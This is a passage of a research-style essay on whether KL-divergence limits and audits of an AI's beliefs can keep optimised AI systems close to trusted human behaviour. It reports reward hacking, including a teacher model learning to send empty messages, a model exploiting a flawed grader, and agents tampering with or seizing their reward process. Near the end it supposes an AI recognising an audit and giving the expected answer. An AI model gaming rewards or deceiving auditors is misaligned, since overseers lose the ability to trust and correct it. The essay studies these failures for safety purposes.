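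Errors in computation can have the same effect as errors in the likelihoods. An AI that updates repeatedly uses each posterior as the prior for the next step, but it usually has only an approximation of that posterior. Owhadi and colleagues warn that later conclusions may be unstable even when the approximation is very close to the exact posterior in total variation distance.

An overseer can make the task manageable by checking only the likelihoods for evidence the AI has actually received. After an alarm, the overseer asks how probable the AI considers that exact report under each of the three hypotheses. If the AI uses the sanctioned prior and each answer is within a factor of 1.5 of the overseer's, its odds between any two hypotheses are off by a factor of at most 2.25, and its posterior for catastrophe lies between 0.19 and 0.54. But likelihood errors compound. After ten alarms, the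 odds could be off by a factor of more than 3,000, so a long series of reports needs a much tighter tolerance.

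## Whether a KL limit holds when the reference is itself learned

The bounds so far assume that the overseer knows the sanctioned prior exactly. Designers rarely have such exact knowledge of a base policy. They usually get one by training a model to predict what trusted people would write or do, and a policy that stays close to this model may still be far from what those people would do. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem on total variation came up earlier, argue that this makes a KL limit unreliable once the agent is capable enough.

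### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Designers want KL(agent‖person) to be small. They can control KL(agent‖imitator), and training on human examples reduces KL(person‖imitator). But KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so small values for these two do not guarantee that KL(agent‖person) is small.

Cohen and colleagues show this with coins. Suppose the person's coin never lands heads, the imitator's lands heads with probability 0.005, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. KL(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero. But KL(agent‖person) is infinite, because the agent's coin sometimes lands heads, which the person's never does. The same construction works for any positive limit.

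Imitators tend to make this kind of error because their training loss is an average over things people did. Ruling out something people do adds a lot to the loss, while giving a little probability to something they never do adds almost nothing. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator should also spread its probability widely, since it has little evidence about what the person would do there.

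An agent that copied the imitator would rarely show the unwanted behaviour, but an optimiser can make it routine. If the imitator behaves in some way with probability q, an agent that always behaves that way, and otherwise follows the imitator, has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from it. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that is 13.8 nats. A limit of 20 nats over a whole conversation therefore lets the agent always show any behaviour that the imitator shows with a probability above about one in 485 million.

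### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction in which the hypotheses are computer programs. Each program gives probabilities for a person's next action, and its prior probability is 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs start out more probable. The imitator updates on the actions of trusted people, then predicts with ξ, the average of the programs' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities.

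Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, such as its total reward, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. By Theorem 1, for any value v below the highest achievable expected utility, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history))] / ln 2

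The KL here covers all of the agent's remaining actions, under whatever observations make it largest. The constant d is the length of some standard code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The last term depends on ξ(history), the probability that the imitator gave to everything so far. It is the hardest term to interpret, but choosing v well can make it small. In words, a nearly optimal policy exists whose distance from the imitator depends on how many bits it takes to describe the goal and the new event, regardless of how safely the trusted people behaved.

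The proof pairs every program with a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions of a nearly optimal agent. If the sum in the brackets is Δ, the twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both give the same probabilities to everything the person did before E, so human data cannot change the odds between them. When E happens, the twins together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the nearly optimal policy gives it, which keeps the KL below Δ × ln 2. (This is tighter than the stated bound, which divides by ln 2.)

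Suppose Δ is 100 bits. The KL is then at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions, which would look like a very strict limit. But KL adds up step by step, so an agent that follows the imitator until E happens still has its full KL allowance at that point.

More human data barely helps, because the amount of data does not appear in the bound. Data can only help by covering the simple events, so that the events still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as log log log t. Their proof uses the event "the clock reaches time T". There is always some later round number, such as 10^100, with a short description. That moment could come long after someone has switched the agent off, so this proof alone is not much cause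 for alarm. Their practical comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive, because developers have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that the data do not contain.

The theorem matters only if near-maximal utility is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. They also prove only that a nearly optimal policy exists within the KL limit, and training might not find it.

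### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test part of the argument, the team used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art for prediction but now far behind. The untuned model played a student and also served as the base policy for a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

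The usual fixed penalty per nat did not work, because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The team instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. They set the budget at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others, or about 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token.

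With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence, but it partly succeeded by using almost the whole budget. Most of the KL came from the first few messages. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so the teacher could continue with little extra KL.

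Doubling the length of the conversation under the same total KL budget halved the KL per token, but it did not make the teacher behave more normally. The teacher sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should watch total KL rather than KL per token.

They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare transcripts in pairs.

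| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the teacher was further from real people than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's remarks with silence. That guess seems plausible, but they did not measure it.

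They acknowledge that both the base model and the fine-tuning were too weak to test the theorem directly. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. The theorem relies on nearly optimal behaviour being simple to describe, and the experiment does not confirm this, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The experiment does confirm that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern with a small total KL. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, and it came from one opening transcript and one reward.

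### Over-optimisation before and since

Researchers had already seen KL-limited training go wrong in a milder way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its verdicts, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked the score from the original. The proxy score kept rising, while the original score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the initial policy, this formula fitted the original score under reinforcement learning:

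score = d × (c₁ − c₂ × ln d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the proxy. A larger proxy or more training data delayed or softened the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the original score at any given KL, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Picking the best of 1,000 samples moves a policy by only about 6 nats, while reinforcement learning moved it much further for a similar gain. They note that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with only a small KL, as the silent teacher later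 did.

In an October 2026 test from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that never exploited a flawed grader before reinforcement learning did so 49.8% of the time afterwards under one of the prompt prefixes. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but mostly by stopping the model from changing at all, and its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method also uses a KL penalty, but penalises outputs that the initial model's default persona rarely produces. This suppressed the exploit and kept the gain in accuracy, which suggests that the choice of reference can matter as much as the size of the penalty.

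### Rewards with heavy tails

Errors in the reward can also make a KL limit fail, even if the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the distribution of the base policy's rewards is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

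To see how, suppose an agent gets a reward above t with probability 10/t and otherwise follows the base policy. This raises its average reward by at least 10. The table gives the KL for two base policies. A reward above t has probability 1/t³ under the first, which is heavy-tailed, and e^(−t) under the second, which is light-tailed.

| t | Agent's probability of a reward above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
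|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the agent with the heavy tail behaves normally 99,999 times in 100,000. If the huge rewards come from errors in the reward model, the agent is no more useful than the base policy, despite its much higher average reward. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

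They then scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models to look for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched automatically for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would be 13 nats from its base and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so this failure seems unlikely for those models. But errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw scores fall anyway.

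Capping the reward removes the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits any rise in the average reward to √(KL/2), which is about 0.07 at a KL of 0.01 nats. A cap does not get around the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which already assumes a utility between 0 and 1. Their agent succeeds by using a total KL of many nats, where Pinsker's bound is above 1 and so doesn't limit the utility.

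### Penalties that grow faster than KL

Chi-squared divergence is a stricter alternative:

χ²(A‖S) = Σ a(h)² / s(h) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. An agent that always does what its base policy does once in a million times is 13.8 nats away in KL but about a million away in chi-squared. The twin argument guarantees only that chi-squared stays below 2^Δ, which is about 10^30 when Δ is 100 bits, so it no longer shows that a modest limit would admit a nearly optimal policy. The coin example still works, because an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a chi-squared of zero from the imitator and infinity from the person.

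Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for chi-squared limits. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

We can write the standardised proxy as r times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving away from the base policy can raise the average error by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement.

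The theorem applies to occupancy measures, which record how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions chosen in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength, where higher is better.

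| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
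| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Changing what the penalty compares generally mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on states alone. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward, which designers normally don't know.

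Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view of KL in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by studying how much data a model needs. If rewards run from 0 to R and the penalty has strength β, the best policy under KL can multiply an action's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under a mix of chi-squared and KL, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limit is about 22,000 under KL and 11 under the mix.

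Huang and colleagues compared their chi-squared method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that uses KL, by training a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. At the usual penalty strength and after one pass through the data, the chi-squared method won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With a penalty ten times weaker, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The chi-squared method was therefore much harder to over-optimise in these tests, which Huang and colleagues call preliminary.

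Another option is to make the reward more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty improved the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with the pessimistic one did better without a penalty, even though it moved far from the base model in KL. A large KL therefore does not seem to prove harm if the reward is reliable for the answers the policy ends up giving.

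### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep KL and change the reference. They use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks its models of the person by posterior probability and keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives that action. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

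Suppose two equally plausible models remain in the earlier tampering example.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ordinary Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person for help | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Do the task properly | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Tamper with the record of rewards | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Leftover, used to consult the person | – | – | – | 0.05 |

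An optimiser could amplify the 0.005 probability of tampering in the ordinary average, but it can't amplify the pessimistic imitator's zero probability, because any policy that tampers has infinite KL divergence from that imitator.

If the true model of the person is among those the imitator keeps, the pessimistic probability it gives an action is never higher than the person's own probability of taking that action. Lowering the reference probabilities can only increase KL, so any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues show that if α is less than δ times the true model's prior probability, the imitator keeps that model forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's requests for help also become rare, because the sum over all time of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

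No one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant way of modelling the person. The guarantee also needs a very small α if the true model is complicated, and the imitator must then keep many competing models, which may disagree. Unprecedented events, which an optimiser can exploit when the imitator is an ordinary one, would probably make this imitator ask for help. Someone must be available to answer, and the agent may still be less capable than an unrestricted one.

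### When the sanctioned prior is learned

An overseer might train a model to imitate experts' probability judgements and use its output as the sanctioned prior. Something close to the coin example can then happen, even if the overseer puts the sanctioned prior first in the KL, as beliefs require. Suppose the experts' prior is again 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001, but the learned reference lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to one in a billion. KL(experts‖reference) is only 0.013 nats. An AI that lowers the probability further, to 10^(−100), is 0.0000002 nats from the reference but 0.22 nats from the experts. It would need about 50 alarms in a row from the better monitor before it took catastrophe seriously.

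Unlike KL, total variation (TV), Wasserstein distance and the logarithm of the density-ratio bound k satisfy the triangle inequality. If the reference is within 0.01 of the experts in TV and the AI is within 0.01 of the reference, the AI is within 0.02 of the experts. Similarly, if k is 2 for each of those two steps, the density ratio between the AI and the experts is at most 4. But the overseer must know how far the reference is from the experts in the same measure. A small KL(experts‖reference) guarantees a small TV but does not bound k.

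The amplification argument applies less directly to beliefs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the base policy as a prior, but the amplification comes from the search for reward, which turns the imitator's small errors into routine behaviour. Like the theorem on total variation, the argument applies to beliefs only if training pushes them in some direction, for example because an AI that believes its actions are safe finishes more tasks. None of these experiments tested whether training does this. An AI also can't save part of its KL allowance for later when the limit is on its prior, because the overseer compares the prior with the reference once, before any evidence arrives.

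The result on heavy tails applies to priors because its core is a theorem about probability distributions in general. If the sanctioned prior over harm is heavy-tailed, an AI whose beliefs are within a tiny KL divergence of it can expect arbitrarily large harm and refuse to act. A heavy-tailed prior over benefits likewise allows the AI to expect enormous benefits and act recklessly.

Neither remedy transfers well. Chi-squared with the AI first is 0.001 both for Q, which dropped the catastrophe, and for R, which doubled its probability, so limiting it restricts exaggeration far more than deletion. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. This makes the agent cautious about its actions, but it is dangerous for estimating hazards, which the agent might then overlook. An overseer who combined several experts' priors this way would adopt the lowest estimate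 of catastrophe among them.

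## Whether an overseer can measure the distance from outside

The guarantees so far are useful only if someone can find out how far the AI's prior is from the sanctioned one. An auditor who did not build the system has to gain access to its prior, then use limited data to estimate the distance. The estimation is better understood, so suppose for now that the auditor can draw hypotheses at random from the AI's prior.

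### Noticing a rare hypothesis

Under the sanctioned prior, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.001, so an auditor who makes 100 draws has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The chance of missing it falls to 5% only after about 3,000 draws. An auditor who stops much earlier can't reliably tell the sanctioned prior from Q, which assigns the catastrophe zero probability. For a one-in-a-billion hazard, the same check takes about 3 billion draws.

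Even so, Q is easier to detect than other priors at the same total variation distance (TV). Each AI in the table has a TV of 0.001 from the sanctioned prior. The auditor already knows which probability to check and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction.

| What the AI has changed | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Dropped the catastrophe (Q) | about 3,000 |
| Doubled the catastrophe's probability (R) | about 16,000 |
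| Moved 0.001 from "harmless" to "mildly harmful" | about 970,000 |

Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) give the general pattern in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* Distinguishing a small probability ε from 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε draws, while distinguishing 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε². An auditor would need about a million draws to enforce a TV limit of 0.001 in full, but only a few thousand to check for the error that matters most here.

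### How the measures compare

An auditor who doesn't know where to look has to test all the hypotheses at once. With n hypotheses, the auditor needs on the order of √n/ε² draws to decide whether the AI's prior equals a known reference or is at least ε away in total variation distance. Daskalakis and colleagues credit this rate to Paninski, who proved it in 2008 for a uniform reference, and to later work that extended it to any known reference. The auditor needs so few draws because it isn't necessary to estimate every probability. When the reference is uniform, it is enough to count how often draws repeat, and repeats begin after about √n draws.

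But an overseer who allows a radius wants to know whether the AI's prior is close, not whether it is identical. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, work out how much harder this is. To tell priors within ε₁ of the reference from priors at least ε₂ away, the auditor needs roughly

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂²

The formula leaves out constant factors and could be too low by a factor of log n. The table applies it and related results to a million hypotheses.

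| What the auditor wants to know | Rough number of draws |
|---|---|
| Is the AI's prior identical to a known reference, or at least 0.1 away in TV? | 100,000 |
| The same, when the auditor can only sample from the reference | 215,000 from each |
| Is it within 0.05 of a known reference, or at least 0.1 away? | 2 to 25 million |

In this example, the auditor could accept every prior within about 0.001 of the reference without needing substantially more draws than when testing for an exact match.

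For KL(AI‖sanctioned), Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no number of draws is enough in general. An AI might give a probability of one in a trillion to a hypothesis that the sanctioned prior rules out. The divergence is then infinite, but the auditor will almost certainly never draw that hypothesis. If the sanctioned prior is uniform, on the order of √n draws are again enough, because none of its probabilities is especially small.

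Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence doesn't help much. After 3,000 draws without a catastrophe, the auditor can be fairly confident that the AI gives catastrophe a probability below 0.001, but can't tell from the draws whether that probability is 0.0001 or zero. KL(sanctioned‖AI) is about 0.0014 nats in the first case and infinite in the second.

The contamination measure ε and the density-ratio bound k depend on whichever probability has changed by the largest proportion, which may be that of the rarest event. Under a contamination limit of 0.01, the AI may not cut the catastrophe's probability by more than 1%. The auditor would need 10 million draws to estimate that probability with a standard error of 1% of its value.

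Wasserstein distance (W1) is finite in most of these cases, but its sampling error depends on how many dimensions the hypotheses have. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average W1 between N draws and the distribution they came from. Their bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) in one dimension and N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, when d is at least 3. If we divide a d-dimensional cube into N equal small cubes, each has sides proportional to N^(−1/d). After N draws, a sizable fraction of the small cubes are still empty, and the probability that belongs in them has to move about the width of a small cube. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many draws in one dimension and 10 billion times as many in ten. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical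 measures*, find the same rate for distributions that are truly d-dimensional.

W1 is easier to estimate for a harm score because the score has only one dimension. In the three-hypothesis example, the typical error is about 0.1 units of harm after 1,000 draws, which is as large as Q's distance from the sanctioned prior. After 100,000 draws, it is about 0.01. The error shrinks more slowly when harm has heavy tails. If the probability of harm above x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5), an example in Fournier and Guillin implies that the error after N draws shrinks no faster than N^(−1/3), so a tenfold reduction takes at least 1,000 times as many draws.

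### Comparing two language models

An auditor can often do better than counting a language model's sampled outputs, because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use these probabilities to compare models. The exact KL divergence can't be computed, because it is a sum over every possible text. The usual method is to sample texts from one model and average the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each text. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative.

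Amini and colleagues also sample texts, but at each position they calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions and add up the results. The calculation includes tokens the model could have written but didn't, so the estimate varies less. They tested the method with 512 prompts on GPT-2, a small and now very old model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews.

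| Estimator | KL, one text per prompt | KL, ten texts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Usual average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| A popular estimator that is never negative | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The popular estimator includes the ratio of the original model's probability to the tuned model's. This ratio is enormous for negative reviews, which the original model often writes and the tuned model almost never does. In theory the estimator is right on average, but here numerical errors also biased it.

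If policy KL is finite, it seems fairly easy to measure for someone who has both models' token probabilities. But because it is an average over prompts, it can miss a change on prompts that the auditor left out.

Outsiders often see only the text a model produces. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test customers can use to find out whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The customer collects texts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether texts from the same source resemble each other more than texts from different sources do. Two texts count as similar if they often have the same token in the same position.

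With 25 prompts and an average of 10 texts per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

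The test requires few resources partly because it checks only whether two models are identical. A harmless change to the software can trigger it, and two different models can pass if they differ in ways that the similarity score misses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It also found that two services running the same model could appear quite different because they used different inference software. Both results concern the texts a model writes, so neither shows what it believes about rare hazards.

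### Eliciting a prior

No one can draw hypotheses directly from a language model's prior. The closest method, mentioned in the first section, comes from *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, by Zhu and Griffiths. It uses each of GPT-4's predictions to generate the data for the next question. For example, they asked GPT-4 how long a man of a given age would live, then picked the next man's age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. Each chain of questions ran for 12 rounds.

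The results look sensible. For the chance that a coin lands heads, GPT-4's answers clustered near 0 and 1, as people's do in similar experiments. The median date for superhuman AI was 2042. In a check on causal judgements, the elicited prior predicted GPT-4's separate answers only slightly better than a flat prior when one thing caused another (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). When one thing prevented another, the elicited prior had a higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but also a higher typical error (0.27 against 0.26).

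The method has two problems with rare hazards. It produced 100 final answers per question, so a one-in-a-thousand hypothesis had only a 10% chance of appearing. GPT-4 also tended to refuse to speculate about sensitive subjects, including disasters such as the next California earthquake.

The method also assumes that the model picks each answer at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines what happens when a model answers deterministically instead. In the running example, suppose an AI holds the sanctioned prior but always names the most probable hypothesis. It answers "harmless" until the better monitor raises an alarm, which eventually happens by chance. The posterior is then 0.311 for harmless, 0.343 for mildly harmful and 0.346 for catastrophic, so the AI answers "catastrophic". A catastrophic action always raises an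 alarm, so the AI gives the same answer in every later round. An auditor using this method would conclude that the AI's prior probability of catastrophe is 1, when it is actually 0.001.

An auditor could instead ask the model for its probabilities directly, which takes one question rather than 3,000 draws. But the model may not use the prior it states. *AutoElicit* (2024) checks for this by fitting a simple predictive model to a language model's answers on a task and comparing the fitted parameters with the prior the language model states.

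The wording of the question can also change the answer. Suppose an AI gives "catastrophe" a probability of 0.001, but gives 0.0005 each to catastrophes caused by software, by hardware and by anything else. Those add up to 0.0015, so the auditor's estimate depends on which version the AI answered. The spread across reasonable wordings limits the accuracy of any audit. If rewording moves the answer between 0.0005 and 0.002, an auditor cannot enforce a k of 2.

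### Whether models update like Bayesians

A prior is only useful for predicting an AI's later beliefs if the AI updates on evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Under this rule, a reasoner can't expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. For example, under the sanctioned prior, the better monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.00289, after which the probability of catastrophe is 0.346. If there is no alarm, the probability of catastrophe is zero. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.00289 × 0.346, or 0.001, which is the prior.

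Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a version of this called the martingale property. They showed a model some data, such as 50 coin flips, and had it continue the sequence. If the order of the data doesn't matter, the model should on average give the same probability of heads for the next flip as for a much later one. If the prediction drifts, the model is in effect learning from data it made up.

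Falck and colleagues tested several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. On coin flips, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when the continuation was twice as long as the data. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. They conclude that these models do not learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same idea directly to the model's token probabilities, which avoids confusing random variation in the samples with a change in belief.

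Those models are old, and newer evidence is more encouraging. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models in October 2026 on invented scientific problems that involved classifying a fictional protein from a series of measurements. Models that answered without first reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models computed exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

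However, Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior, so these results show that a model can update a prior it is given, not that it has a stable one of its own. They tested the models' own beliefs separately, using forecasting questions about real events. They checked whether a model gave the same probability to two descriptions of one event, whether its probabilities added up to 1, and whether it ever rated an event as less likely than a special case of it. The answers were mostly coherent within a chat but not across separate chats.

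This suggests that the overseer could instead give the AI the sanctioned prior and have it calculate the posterior with code. An auditor could then check the calculation, but the measure still needs care. To avoid dividing by zero, Filbry and colleagues raise every probability below one in a million to that figure before they calculate KL. This is reasonable for scoring protein classification, but it would reduce KL(sanctioned‖Q) from infinity to about 0.006 nats.

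### Stated beliefs, internal activity and actions

An AI that states the right posterior may still not act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using three open models that played games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They asked each model what it believed about the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and trained linear probes, simple statistical models that predict those facts from the network's internal activity just before it chooses a move.

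The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five tasks. The exception was a task that involved guessing a secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activity. The internal beliefs still gave too much weight to the first and latest events, and drifted away from Bayesian updating as a game went on.

The models' actions did not reliably follow either kind of belief. In about 95% of games, the model earned less than it would have by acting optimally on the beliefs the probes decoded. When the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' actions followed them more closely, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. An overseer who puts a sanctioned prior in the prompt should therefore not assume that the AI will use it well.

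Probes that read an AI's internal activity could help an auditor who distrusts what the AI says about itself, but they measure something slightly different from belief. Sobotka and colleagues trained theirs to predict the truth, so the probes recover the most accurate information that a linear model can extract from the network. If a system held good information about a hazard but acted as if it had deleted it, a probe would still find that information. Training a probe also requires many cases with known answers, and few exist for catastrophes.

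An outside auditor may not be able to use probes. Sobotka and colleagues chose open models because the services that offer closed ones, such as GPT-5, do not give outsiders access to the network's internal activity. To probe a closed model, the auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

### Limiting predictions instead

A sceptic could say that all these methods look for something that doesn't exist, because no single distribution describes the beliefs of an AI that gives different probabilities in separate chats. Work by Falck and colleagues helps make this objection precise. Bruno de Finetti proved that a system's predictions about a series of similar observations come from some prior over fixed chances if and only if the order of the observations makes no difference. A system that violates this condition has no such prior, so the distance from that prior to the sanctioned one is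 undefined, not just hard to measure.

The best reply is that an overseer can limit the AI's predictions rather than its prior. Cohen and colleagues define their KL limit on policies this way, comparing two policies' probabilities for future actions without mentioning a prior. An overseer could write a similar limit for forecasts by working out what the sanctioned prior predicts after each possible series of reports and requiring the AI's predictions to stay close to those predictions.

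This would make Q much easier to catch.

| Question to the AI | Sanctioned prior | Q |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an alarm? | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| If there has been one alarm, how likely is a second? | 35% | 0.6% |

Before any alarm, the forecasts differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the auditor can clearly distinguish them with a single hypothetical question, without having to sample a rare event. This applies the "what if" method from the discussion of surprising evidence to the AI instead of to the analyst's own prior. It relies on the AI answering a hypothetical question as it would respond to a real alarm, and an AI that recognised the audit could give the expected answer instead. Incoherence is less of an obstacle, because the auditor can ask in many separate chats and require every answer to be within the limit.

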